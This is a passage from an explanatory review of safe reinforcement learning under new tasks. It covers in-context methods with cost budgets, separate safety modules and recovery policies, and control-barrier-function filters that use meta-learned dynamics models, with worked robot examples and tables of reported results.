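Neither the encoder nor the filter can identify a constraint if safe experience contains no information about it. Suppose a robot faces one of two tasks, with speed limits of 1 and 2 m/s, and its only safety signal is a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds the limit. At speeds up to 1 m/s, the cost is zero on both tasks, so the robot can't tell them apart. It must either drive faster and risk a violation or stay within 1 m/s forever. The measurement $h$ in Li and colleagues' theory can avoid this problem. If $h$ is the limit minus the robot's speed, a robot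 moving at 0.5 m/s measures 0.5 on one task and 1.5 on the other, so it learns the limit without approaching it.

*Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, a later preprint by Xue, Zhang and colleagues that shares several authors with COSTA, uses such yes-or-no costs. Its encoder processes time steps with a cost separately from those without one, so that a few steps with a cost still affect the output for a long trajectory. But the policy identifies its task from expert trajectories, one for a task it has trained on and several for an unseen task, so another agent must already have performed the new task well before this one starts.

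## Can a sequence model keep to a cost limit by reading its own history?

CASRL, ISDAC and COSTA turn the context into an estimate of the task or its dynamics, and the agent acts on that estimate. In in-context reinforcement learning, a network with fixed weights instead reads the raw record of what the agent has done on the current task, across many episodes, and outputs the next action without a separate estimate. The agent improves as the record grows. RL² already worked this way with a recurrent network. Recent methods mostly use transformers, which can draw directly on any part of the record.

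Meta-training can take two forms. In algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2023, an ordinary learning algorithm runs on many tasks, and the network learns to predict the next action in its complete learning histories, from unskilled early episodes to skilled late ones. The network therefore imitates the improvement as well as the finished policy. Alternatively, the network acts in the training tasks itself and learns from the reward it collects over a whole sequence of episodes.

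Designers hope the network learns a general way of learning. An agent at the fork that only weighs "hazard on the left" against "hazard on the right" cannot represent a hazard on both sides, whereas a rule such as "do not repeat what just cost something" applies to any layout. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues cite two results as evidence of such generalisation, though neither involved cost limits. Laskin and colleagues' agent adapted to choice problems whose best options were the opposite of those in training, and Kirsch and colleagues' agent went from controlling a simulated four-legged robot to balancing a pole. The drawback is that there is no explicit belief to inspect, so if the network has only memorised how to recognise its training tasks, its designers may not find out until it meets a different one.

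### A cost limit on every episode

Moeini and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2025, and its ICML 2026 version calls the method SCARED. The agent faces one new task for $K$ episodes. If $J_k$ and $J_{C,k}$ are the expected reward and cost of episode $k$, the problem is

$$\max_\theta\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_k(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C,k}(\pi_\theta)\le d\;\text{ for every } k.$$

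Cheap later episodes cannot make up for an expensive first one.

This is slightly weaker than safe exploration, because each expectation also averages over what happened in earlier episodes. Suppose the delivery robot misjudges its floor in one run out of ten and then speeds for all 20 seconds of its second episode. In the other runs it never speeds. The expected cost of the second episode is 2, which meets the limit, but the policy that follows a misjudgement costs 20. Under Ni and Kamgarpour's definition, that policy would be a violation.

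An agent can satisfy the constraint in its first episode on every task only if some single policy satisfies it on all of them. That policy may react to costs within the episode.

### One multiplier for all episodes

The textbook approach gives each of the $K$ constraints its own multiplier. This fixes the number of episodes before training starts, and if some training runs are shorter, the multipliers for late episodes get fewer updates and training becomes unstable. Moeini and colleagues use a single multiplier $\lambda$ and charge only for episodes over the limit:

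$$\sum_{k}J_k(\pi)-\lambda\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\;J_{C,k}(\pi)-d\big).$$

After each policy update, $\lambda$ changes in proportion to the worst episode's excess, $\max_k J_{C,k}-d$, and never falls below zero. With $d=2$ and expected costs of 5, 2 and 0 in three episodes, the penalty is $3\lambda$, and the excess of 3 raises $\lambda$. A single multiplier on the summed costs would respond to a total excess of only 1, because the third episode is 2 below the limit and would offset part of the first episode's excess.

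The delivery robot on the slipperiest floor shows why only cost above the limit is charged. Each second at 4 m/s instead of 1 m/s gains 3 metres and adds 1 to the cost. If $\lambda$ is below 3, the robot does better by exceeding the limit. At any $\lambda$ above 3, the best policy speeds for exactly two seconds, the most the limit allows. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty with $\lambda=5$ would also charge for those two seconds, so the robot would never speed. The one-sided charge therefore works even when $\lambda$ is larger than necessary, which helps when the same $\lambda$ has to serve many tasks and limits.

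The paper's theorem generalises this example. It assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and continuous in the policy, that an optimal feasible policy exists, and that the multiplier formulation has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. Under these assumptions, if the two updates leave a policy and multiplier unchanged, the policy is feasible and optimal. Conversely, the updates leave every optimal policy unchanged when it is paired with a large enough multiplier. The theorem describes where training could settle on a training task, but it doesn't show that training gets there, which Moeini and colleagues leave open. It also doesn't apply to test tasks.

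The implementation is stricter than the formula. It trains one critic for reward and one for cost, and applies the cost penalty to every action in an episode whose measured cost exceeded the limit. A policy that costs 4 in half its episodes and nothing in the rest meets a limit of 2 on average, but the algorithm still penalises the episodes that cost 4.

### The remaining budget as an input

SCARED's network also receives the remaining budget, which is the limit minus the cost so far in the current episode. For each training history, the algorithm draws a starting budget at random, for example between 10 and 50 in the navigation tasks. The budget resets at the start of each episode, so the agent cannot carry over what it doesn't use. One network learns to act under many limits, and a user can change the limit without retraining.

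Seeing its history also makes it easier for the model to respect the limit in each episode. A delivery robot that is allowed two seconds of speeding can see when it has used them up and slow down. A policy that sees only its speed and position would have to aim to stay within the limit on average.

Moeini and colleagues' distillation baseline, Safe AD, takes a target for the remaining reward as well as a cost budget, so the user must choose a pair that is achievable. On the slipperiest floor, the delivery robot can cover at most 20 metres without speeding, so asking it for 26 metres at zero cost would fail. SCARED needs only the budget and pursues whatever reward that budget allows.

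### The experiments

Moeini and colleagues built five environments in which the agent cannot directly observe some of the information it needs. In SafeDarkRoom, it moves through a 9 × 9 grid, perceives only its own position, and has to find a hidden goal among 25 hidden obstacles, each of which costs 1 every time the agent steps on it. The Point and Car robots search for a goal among hazards without range sensors. Half-Cheetah and Ant have to run under a speed limit that they discover only by exceeding it. The agent gets 50 episodes of up to 30 steps in the grid and 20 episodes of up to 75 steps in the other environments. In both cases the full history is at most 1,500 steps, which is the length the network can read.

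No algorithm can make exploration completely safe in the grid and navigation tasks, because the agent learns where an obstacle is by hitting it. If the obstacles were spread evenly over the grid, a walk through eight unvisited cells would hit about 2.5 of them. With a budget of 1, the agent often has to choose between staying put, which is safe but earns nothing, and making a first search that will probably exceed the budget.

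The baselines were Safe AD, MAML with a cost penalty, and Xu and Zhu's method. SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell from episode to episode in all five environments. Safe AD also improved on both measures in the grid, but more slowly. In the navigation tasks its reward improved but its cost did not fall, and with Ant its cost rose while its reward declined. Xu and Zhu's method earned good reward on the running tasks but did not reduce violations, and MAML with a penalty failed throughout.

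The two gradient-based methods are at a disadvantage in this comparison because their policies carry nothing from one episode to the next except updated weights, which makes searching for a hidden goal very hard. The results show that memory helps in tasks built around hidden objects, but they are weaker evidence about tasks where the agent can see the hazards.

The paper shows its results as curves. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports average results from a later run of SCARED on 100 test tasks per environment. In the grid, where budgets ranged from 1 to 15, SCARED averaged a reward of 0.62 and a cost of 1.66 per episode. In Ant and Half-Cheetah, where budgets ranged from 0 to 5, the average costs were 1.34 and 1.84. These averages are well below most of the budgets, but they combine tasks with tight and generous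 budgets, so they don't show how often an episode went over its budget.

### Tighter and looser budgets

When Moeini and colleagues varied the budget, SCARED's total reward rose with it in every environment. The highest cost of any episode in a run followed the requested budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. The baselines showed no consistent response, and in the grid, Safe AD earned less reward as its budget grew.

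SCARED looked worse in the later rerun when the budget was tight. With a budget near 1 in the grid, it collected a total reward below 10 over a run, while the same policy with an added filter collected more than 40 and stayed within budget, so SCARED was more cautious than the limit required. Both findings can be true, because the highest-cost episode of a run may use up the budget while the others use little of it.

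### How different the test tasks are

In the grid and navigation tasks, goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, during training and mostly near the edge during testing. The probability of a location is proportional to $e^{-\alpha r}$ in training and $e^{\alpha r}$ in testing, where $r$ is the distance from the centre and $\alpha=0.5$. Moeini and colleagues chose this shift to test more than interpolation, which is all an agent needs when a new goal lies between familiar ones. They prove that the overlap between the two distributions goes to zero as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

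At $\alpha=0.5$, the training and test goals still overlap a good deal. About 72 percent of training goals and 23 percent of test goals are within about 3.2 steps of the centre of the 9 × 9 grid. The proof uses the squared distance instead. If the experiments did too, about 94 percent of test goals would be in the four corners, and the shift would be far larger. A whole map of 25 obstacles is much less likely than a single goal to resemble one from training, so in that sense the tasks are new. But the grid, the movements and the kind of hazard are the same, and a good search routine that starts from the centre should still work at the edge.

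The running tasks are an easier test because their speed limits, though new to the agent, come from the training range. Moeini and colleagues classify them as unseen tasks within the distribution.

### What the method needs

Moeini and colleagues state three limits of the method. It needs cost signals from the problem. It also needs a suitable budget, and choosing one may take domain knowledge or calibration. Finally, it does not remove the risk from unmodelled hazards or adversarial conditions. They recommend using it alongside human oversight and further safety mechanisms.

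Unlike methods that use costs only in training, this approach also needs cost signals at deployment, because the agent finds hazards by reading past costs. If a collision sensor fails, a dangerous cell looks the same in the history as a safe one. The budget is also easier to set in a grid, where it is a count of obstacles, than for a robot whose costs combine near misses, excess speed and wear.

### Better histories to imitate

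Some of SCARED's lead came from weak baselines. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) replaced Safe AD's training histories. The original histories came from a standard constrained learner that improves over time but never demonstrates how to search for something hidden while incurring little cost. The new ones come from a hand-built teacher that sees only what the student will see. It searches more boldly when more budget remains, avoids places where it has already incurred cost, and exploits the goal or speed limit once it has found it.

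Safe AD had negative reward on both running tasks in its earlier evaluation. When it was trained on the new histories, its reward reached 207 with Half-Cheetah and 351 with Ant, and its success rate with Car rose from about 5 to 49 percent. The two evaluations used different tasks and settings, so these gains can't be credited to the teacher alone. Kwon and colleagues did not compare the improved Safe AD with SCARED, because SCARED trains by interacting with the environments.

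They also tested how much the network's response to a budget depends on training on varied budgets. When every history starts with the largest budget, the network sees a small remaining budget only after the teacher has used a lot of it. Drawing the starting budget at random raised Safe AD's reward in the grid by 0.17 and cut its average cost by about 0.8 per episode. Reward also rose in the other environments, but cost rose in some and fell in others.

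Their second change, A-Lag, adds a correction between episodes. A small extra output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the agent samples from

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and two equally likely actions whose predicted costs are 0 and 1, the cheaper one's probability rises to 73 percent. $\lambda$ starts at zero on each new task, goes up after an episode that exceeds its budget and comes down after one that does not. The weights stay fixed. Over three training seeds, with a random budget for each run, the results on test tasks were:

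| Environment | Reward, Safe AD | Reward, A-Lag | Episodes over budget, Safe AD | Episodes over budget, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (13 × 13 grid) | 0.894 | 0.832 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Point | 0.173 | 0.164 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car | 0.489 | 0.461 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but it still exceeded its budget in roughly one episode in six. In Half-Cheetah, it exceeded the budget more often than Safe AD despite its lower average cost. The teacher also exceeded the budget in 5 to 33 percent of its episodes, depending on its skill and the environment, and imitating the teacher does not train the student to do better.

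A-Lag's multiplier also accounts only for the cost of the next step. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a given history, a larger $\lambda$ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. The cost of the whole episode can still rise. With Ant, the adaptive multiplier raised the average from 3.54, the same network's cost at $\lambda=0$, to 4.08.

### Checking each action against the budget

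The filter that helped SCARED at tight budgets, the Q-barrier, uses cost predictions that reach further ahead. In the shielding paper, Kwon and colleagues point out that the remaining budget affects SCARED only through what the network learned in training, and that SCARED never compares an action's likely cost with that budget. The Q-barrier adds this comparison. Four safety critics predict the cost of the rest of the episode after each candidate action. The filter takes the highest prediction and multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the amount by which that prediction exceeds the remaining budget. If the remaining budget is 1 and two equally likely actions are predicted to cost 0.5 and 3, the second action's probability drops from 50 to about 12 percent.

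| Environment | Reward, SCARED | Reward with filter | Cost, SCARED | Cost with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Half-Cheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

The filter improved both reward and cost in the grid and with Ant. With Half-Cheetah, it reduced reward by 39 percent, perhaps because the learned dynamics model was least accurate there. With Point and Car, the filtered agent earned more reward than plain SCARED, but its costs were higher at first. They became lower from the third episode on with Point and from the second with Car. The remaining breaches of the average-cost limit occurred at budgets close to zero.

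Kwon and colleagues' objective here limits the cost averaged over all $K$ episodes, so it allows high costs in early episodes that SCARED's constraint forbids. They prove that the budget margin can shrink in one step by at most the critic's error plus the error in the predicted next state. This bound relies on a one-step check, and on test tasks the critic passed a version of that check in only 70 to 90 percent of transitions. The filter they deployed is also looser than the one in the proof, because it inflates the remaining budget by 25 or 50 percent, depending on the environment, before comparing against it.

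## Should safety be handled by a separate module?

The Q-barrier improved SCARED in the grid without changing SCARED's weights. It works outside the policy, and some researchers have argued that safety should be handled by this kind of component from the start, mainly because adaptation can make the policy less cautious.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a thrust of 0.25 and then works for a month in a dry warehouse, where $\mu=1$ and full thrust is safe. The reward pushes the thrust up to 1, and nothing in the robot's experience there preserves what the network had learned about wet floors. On the next wet floor, the robot reaches 4 m/s. A second network could measure the friction with a gentle push and cap the thrust accordingly. If its weights stay fixed, the month on the dry floor has no effect on it.

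The benefit depends on what the module has learned. If it trained only on floors with $\mu$ of at least 0.5, it might cap the thrust at 0.5, which is too high for the slipperiest floor. A cap of 0.25 is safe on every floor but gives up most of the distance possible on a dry one.

### Instincts that evolve

Animals avoid some dangers without learning about them. Rats, for example, avoid a compound in carnivore urine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) applies this idea to artificial agents. Its Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks (MLIN) combine a policy network that changes on each new task with an instinct network that stays fixed.

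Both networks receive the same observations. The policy proposes a noisy action $a_P$. The instinct produces an action of its own, $a_I$, and a suppression signal $m$, with one value between 0 and 1 for each component of the action. The agent executes

$$a=m\odot a_P+(1-m)\odot a_I,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. If the policy proposes a step of 0.1 towards a hazard, $m$ is 0.2 and the instinct's action is a step of 0.05 the other way, the agent backs off by 0.02.

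The outer loop is an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 480. Each individual consists of the policy's starting weights and exploration noise, a learning rate, and the instinct's weights. On each of four tasks, the agent explores for 2,000 steps, updates its policy by reinforcement learning, and runs a final episode without noise. An individual's fitness is the reward from the final episodes minus a penalty for every hazard violation during exploration. The algorithm then discards the learned changes, makes randomly altered copies of the best tenth of the population, and repeats. Unlike MAML's, this outer loop also selects for safe exploration.

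Grbic and Risi tested MLIN on a flat map with four hazard zones and four possible goals. The agent senses its position and nearby hazards but not the goal, which it has to find from a reward equal to the negative distance. Each step inside a hazard costs it 10 in reward. The results are averages over 20 repetitions, with 4,000 steps of exploration and one policy update:

| Agent | Distance score (0 is best) | Hazard violations |
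|---|---|---|
| MLIN | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Meta-learning without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| MLIN with the instinct removed | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| MLIN with a random policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

Meta-learning without an instinct was as safe as MLIN, but it often failed to reach the goal. The score appears to be the agent's distance from the goal, added up over an episode of 20 steps. If so, an agent that never left the start would score about −12.7. Results without an instinct varied widely between repetitions, but the average suggests that the agent often avoided the hazards by making little progress. In this experiment, the instinct let the agent move around safely.

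The last two rows show that safety depends on both the instinct and the policy's starting weights. Without the instinct, the evolved policy still had far fewer violations than an untrained one. The instinct cut a random policy's violations by more than half, but left hundreds of times as many as MLIN had. It had evolved alongside one starting policy and was much less effective with another.

The test was also easy in that a network that receives its position could memorise the map. The hazards stayed in the same places in every task, and the four goals were the same as during evolution.

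### An instinct from a single task

Two nested training loops take a lot of computation. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) dropped the outer loop and trained the instinct on a single task. They used a modified version of Safety Gym, a library of simulated robot tasks with hazards, in which a point robot senses its surroundings with distance sensors.

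In the first stage of pretraining, a policy learns to reach a goal on a map without hazards. In the second, its weights stay fixed while the instinct learns to keep the robot out of 24 hazards added to the map. The policy drives straight at the goal, so it commits many violations for the instinct to learn from, in a setting where they do no harm. The instinct is then fixed and guards a new policy with random weights on a different task. It also takes the policy's proposed action as an input, because it has to work with policies it was not trained with.

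The difficulty is to train an instinct that intervenes only when it has to. Its reward at each step is

$$r_I=(1-100\,h)\cdot m\cdot 15\,r,$$

where $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, $r$ is the progress towards the goal, and $m$ is now a single number that gives the policy's share of control. If the robot gets 0.01 closer to the goal and the policy has full control, the instinct earns 0.15. At a share of 0.1 it earns only 0.015, so it pays to leave the policy alone. The same progress inside a hazard earns −14.85, which cancels 99 safe steps. (As printed, the formula also pays +14.85 for moving 0.01 away from the goal inside a hazard, because two of its factors are then negative.) Grbic and Risi found the constants 100 and 15 by search. A larger penalty makes the instinct more conservative.

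The instinct was transferred to two other tasks. In Buttons, the robot has to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In Push, it has to cross a grid of 20 hazards and then push a box to a target. The two baselines were a policy that started from random weights and a policy pretrained on the original task with hazards but without an instinct. Both had a hazard penalty in their reward, tuned separately for each task.

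On Buttons, the pretrained policy had far fewer collisions than the random one, and the agent with the instinct had fewer still. Its median was 608 unsafe steps over about 64,500 training episodes, or roughly one per hundred episodes. On Push, both baselines had large spikes of collisions early in training, while the agent with the instinct avoided hazards almost completely. Final task performance was similar on Push and slightly lower with the instinct on Buttons, where the robot moved more carefully.

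These results support the argument about lost caution, because the pretrained baseline had learned to avoid hazards but still hit many once training on a new task began. However, neither baseline used a constrained method such as CPO, so the comparison is only with a fixed penalty. The transfer also assumes, as Grbic and Risi state, that hazards look the same to the sensors in every task. The modified simulator kept the hazard sensors the same and gave the goal and the buttons separate sensors.

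### Recovery policies

An instinct blends its own action into the policy's. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, switched between two policies instead. The task policy learns only from reward. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation,

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor. If the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to lower that estimate, acts instead. ISDAC's safety actor has the same role.

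Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a single policy responsible for both the task and safety has to explore and be cautious at the same time, and that this conflict can make it worse at the task. With separate policies, an agent can also learn about safety from data that contain no successful attempts at the task. The researchers collected such data by steering simulated agents into the nearest obstacle.

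Switching policies complicates learning because, if the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns away, the recorded outcome comes from the turn, not the proposed action. Recovery RL therefore records the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns as if driving at a wall led to a turn. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. MLIN similarly uses the proposed action, not the blended one, in its policy updates. The drawback is that this training does little to make the policy itself cautious, so the agent may need the module permanently.

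The experiments covered six simulated problems, with ten runs each, and three runs on a real surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The main measure was the ratio of successes to violations. In simulation, this ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best of five methods that put both aims into one policy. On the real arm, it was about three times as high.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested variants of the method on a simulated task in which an arm lifts a block without toppling others. Skipping the pretraining on recorded violations made performance much worse. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy once the agent began to act hurt performance much less, but the task and the dynamics were the same as in the recorded data.

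### MESA: a safety critic that adapts

A fixed critic can become wrong when the dynamics change. A robot that loses power in one leg can fall after a movement that used to be safe, even though falling is as bad as before. In *MESA*, Luo and colleagues therefore adapted the critic. They contrast this with Grbic and Risi's approach, which uses a single filter for all tasks.

The method first applies MAML to the critic, using recorded data from several training tasks. It then fine-tunes the critic on a small recorded dataset from the new task, taking up to 500 gradient steps, and trains the recovery policy on the same data. Finally, the agent learns the new task with Recovery RL while continuing to update the critic and the recovery policy.

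The tasks differ only in their dynamics, and the states that count as unsafe stay the same. The small dataset comes from a random policy that continues after a violation, and it contains many:

| Problem | What changes | Time steps per training task | Time steps from the new task | Unsafe steps among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | How actions move the agent | 10,000 | about 100 | 15 |
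| Navigation 2 | How actions move the agent | 10,000 | about 200 | 36 |
| Cart-pole | Pole length | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Half-Cheetah | Which joint has no power | 400,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | Which joint has no power | 400,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

Luo and colleagues compared MESA with Recovery RL trained only on the small dataset and with a multi-task version, whose critic trained on all the recorded data without MAML and then took the same number of steps on the small dataset. With Half-Cheetah and Ant, MESA had clearly fewer violations, by up to a factor of two, at similar task performance. The methods were about equal on cart-pole. The multi-task critic was nearly as good as MESA in the navigation problems, where Luo and colleagues suggest that the set of safe actions barely changes. Meta-learning the critic therefore helped most where the change in dynamics altered which actions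 were safe.

They also tested a planning method called CARL (cautious adaptation for reinforcement learning). It had few violations with Half-Cheetah and Ant because it made little progress, much like the single meta-learned network in the instinct experiments.

The violation counts cover only the last phase. With Ant, the random policy had already spent 11,200 time steps in unsafe states on the new task before the count began. The comparison with the multi-task critic is still fair, since both had the same data, but the adaptation would hardly be safe if those data had to be collected on a real robot. MESA performed almost as well with a quarter of the Half-Cheetah data, or about ten episodes, but clearly worse with an eighth. At the same rate, those ten episodes would still include about 600 unsafe steps.

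The check can also miss distant collisions. With MESA's default settings of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$ and a threshold of 0.1, a collision that is certain to happen eleven steps later has a value of $0.8^{11}$, or about 0.086, which is below the threshold. A robot that needs more than ten steps to stop could therefore be unable to avoid a collision by the time the recovery policy takes over.

The comparisons show that meta-learning improves adaptation, but none included a critic that stayed frozen on the new task, so they don't measure how much better it is to adapt the critic than to keep it fixed.

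### Evidence on freezing and strictness

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, come closer to that comparison. They train a model to predict how many steps away the nearest unsafe state is. The policy receives this prediction as an extra input, and the model doesn't override anything. They trained the model on a Safety Gym button task and moved it to a goal task. With its weights frozen, the transferred model sped up learning and brought the cost down sooner, but a model trained from scratch on the goal task ended up better because hazards are distributed differently in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the transferred model kept the early advantage and matched the final performance of training from scratch.

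This favours starting with a transferred module and letting it adapt. But when the module works, the agent rarely fails, which leaves little data for adapting it. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, ran into this problem with a real robot arm that pushed fragile objects, avoided a moving obstacle and played a simple form of soccer. Their method, FARL, pretrains a recovery policy and a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead, then freezes both while the task policy keeps learning on the robot. They froze the recovery policy because failures were too rare to tune it, and observed that this made exploration safer. They report 73.1 percent fewer failures needing human intervention and 11.3 percent better performance on average.

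FARL's theorem assumes that safe actions are, on average, better for the task than risky ones. This assumption makes sense when a failure ends the episode, as when the arm breaks a glass. It doesn't hold for the delivery robot, which covers more distance by speeding, so a module that prevents speeding must reduce its reward.

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) pretrained a safety policy in simulation, froze it, and let it guard a new policy that was learning to reach goals with a cart-pole or a drone. With the cart-pole, the guarded agent reached about 70 percent of its goals, compared with 98 percent for an unguarded one, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the safe region. It made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and in some runs none. With the drone, the guarded agent made at most 7 mistakes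 and succeeded almost as often as the unguarded one.

The guard's strictness is set by a threshold on how many steps the safety policy would need to bring the system back to a calm state. For the cart-pole, a threshold of 30 steps gave no mistakes in any run, but the agent reached few goals. A threshold of 70 gave better coverage but far more mistakes. The best compromise used 70 for handing control to the safety policy and 30 for handing it back. For the drone, separate thresholds made things worse. The right setting did not carry over even between two small simulations, and searching for it on a real robot means accepting some mistakes.

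Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that the safety policy was already in control during every cart-pole mistake they analysed, but it had taken over too late. The critics' estimates differed widely just before these failures, a sign that pretraining had rarely covered such states. One pretrained safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25. Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that in most of their tasks the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred. The recovery policy therefore has to be competent in the states where it takes over, even if the critic is accurate. A new task can easily lead the agent to states that it never reached in the old one.

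*SafeAdapt* (2026) protects the caution learned on the original task without a separate module. It computes a set of policy weights that are certified safe on that task and, after each update on the new task, moves the weights back into the set. This prevents forgetting by construction, in small environments where the unsafe actions are known. But the certificate covers only the original task, and the set may contain no policy that does the new task well. Like a frozen module, the method preserves what was safe before, even if that is no longer right.

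Other recent work adjusts protection to the current risk. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) presents a method for automated lane changes in which a teacher policy intervenes when safety requires it. The teacher influences learning less as the student comes to satisfy the constraint. This helps keep the protection from being too strict, but a student that has learned to act without the teacher can again become less cautious on the next task.

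A safety module can adapt without violating constraints if the designer specifies the unsafe states and the module can learn the new dynamics from safe motion. Filters based on barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions for staying inside a safe set, rely on both assumptions.

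## Can a learned model of the new dynamics screen out unsafe actions?

In filters based on control barrier functions, the designer describes the safe region with a function of the state, and a model of the dynamics predicts how each action would change that function's value.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function $h$ gives every state $x$ a number that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, consider systems whose state changes at the rate

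$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the action, $f$ is the drift (the motion that occurs without any action) and $g$ determines how strongly the action affects the state. In its simplest form, the barrier condition on the action is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\;\ge\;-\kappa\,h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is large, but does not let it fall at all at the edge. Even if the agent always lets $h$ fall as fast as the condition permits, $h$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\kappa t}$, which never reaches zero. A sufficiently smooth policy that always meets the condition therefore never leaves the safe set.

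A function is a control barrier function only if every state has at least one available action that meets the condition. Distance to a wall often fails this test. A car driving toward the wall at 1 m/s that can brake at up to 2 m/s² needs 0.25 metres to stop, so at 0.1 metres from the wall it will crash even though its distance is still positive. Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the wall fixes this. Another solution, the high-order barrier function, also applies a similar condition to the rate of change of $h$.

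To use the condition as a safety filter, the agent solves a small optimisation problem at every time step. It looks for the permitted action closest to the action $u_{\text{prop}}$ that its policy proposes:

$$\min_u\;\|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the barrier condition.}$$

The condition is linear in $u$, so a computer can solve this problem many times a second. Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly and is 0.2 metres from a wall. Its proposed velocity is 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it. With $\kappa=1$, it may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it at 0.5 m/s.

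### A wall and an unknown drift

Now let the robot move along a line with velocity $u+w$, where $w$ is a drift that it does not know, such as a push from the wind. The wall is at $x=1$, the barrier function is $h=1-x$ and $\kappa$ is 1. Since $h$ falls at the rate $u+w$, the condition is $u+w\le 1-x$. At $x=0.8$ the action has to satisfy

$$u\le 0.2-w.$$

Suppose the robot estimates the drift at 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A cautious filter assumes a drift two standard deviations above the estimate, or 0.3, and requires $u\le-0.1$. If the estimate is right, $u=-0.1$ cancels the drift and the robot stops 0.2 metres from the wall. The robot can measure its velocity and subtract $u$ to learn about $w$. If the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, 24 measurements reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.02. If the estimate is still 0.1, the filter now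 assumes a drift of 0.14 and allows $u\le0.06$, so the robot can come within 0.04 metres of the wall.

If the true drift is 0.5, far outside the estimate, the condition requires $u\le-0.3$, and the action 0.06 violates it. The robot moves towards the wall at 0.56 m/s. The filter slows the robot as it gets closer, but not by enough, and the robot crosses the wall after about 0.44 seconds unless the estimate improves.

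### What earlier tasks contribute

Before the first measurement, the filter has only its prior, the robot's initial distribution over drifts. If the prior's standard deviation were 1, the filter would have to allow for a drift of 2.1 and require $u\le-1.9$, which would leave a robot with a top speed of 1 no permitted action. Meta-learning sets the prior from the drifts in earlier tasks, so the standard deviation can start at a smaller value, such as 0.1.

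Earlier tasks can also reveal the shape of the drift. Suppose they show that it always has the form $w=c\,x$, with a different $c$ in each task. A robot can then measure the drift far from the wall, at $x=0.2$, and use that to predict it at $x=0.8$, although any measurement error becomes four times as large. Without knowing this form, the robot would have to approach the wall to learn the drift there.

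The usual model for both kinds of knowledge is Bayesian linear regression on learned features. A neural network turns the state into features $\psi(x)$, and the model predicts the unknown quantity as a weighted sum, $\theta^\top\psi(x)$. Meta-training fits the network and a Gaussian prior over the weights $\theta$ to data from many tasks. On a new task the network stays fixed, and Bayes' rule gives the updated Gaussian in closed form, without gradient steps.

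### Learning the unknown part of the condition

In *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) use this model in a method called MAP-SAC. They assume that $f$ and $g$ are known and that each task adds an unknown disturbance to the drift. The robot needs to learn only the disturbance's effect on $h$, a single number $\Delta(x)$ in each state, which is simpler than learning a full model of the dynamics. It obtains samples of $\Delta(x)$ by measuring how fast $h$ changes and subtracting the rate predicted from $f$ and $g$.

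With $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ for the model's predicted mean and standard deviation of $\Delta(x)$, the condition becomes

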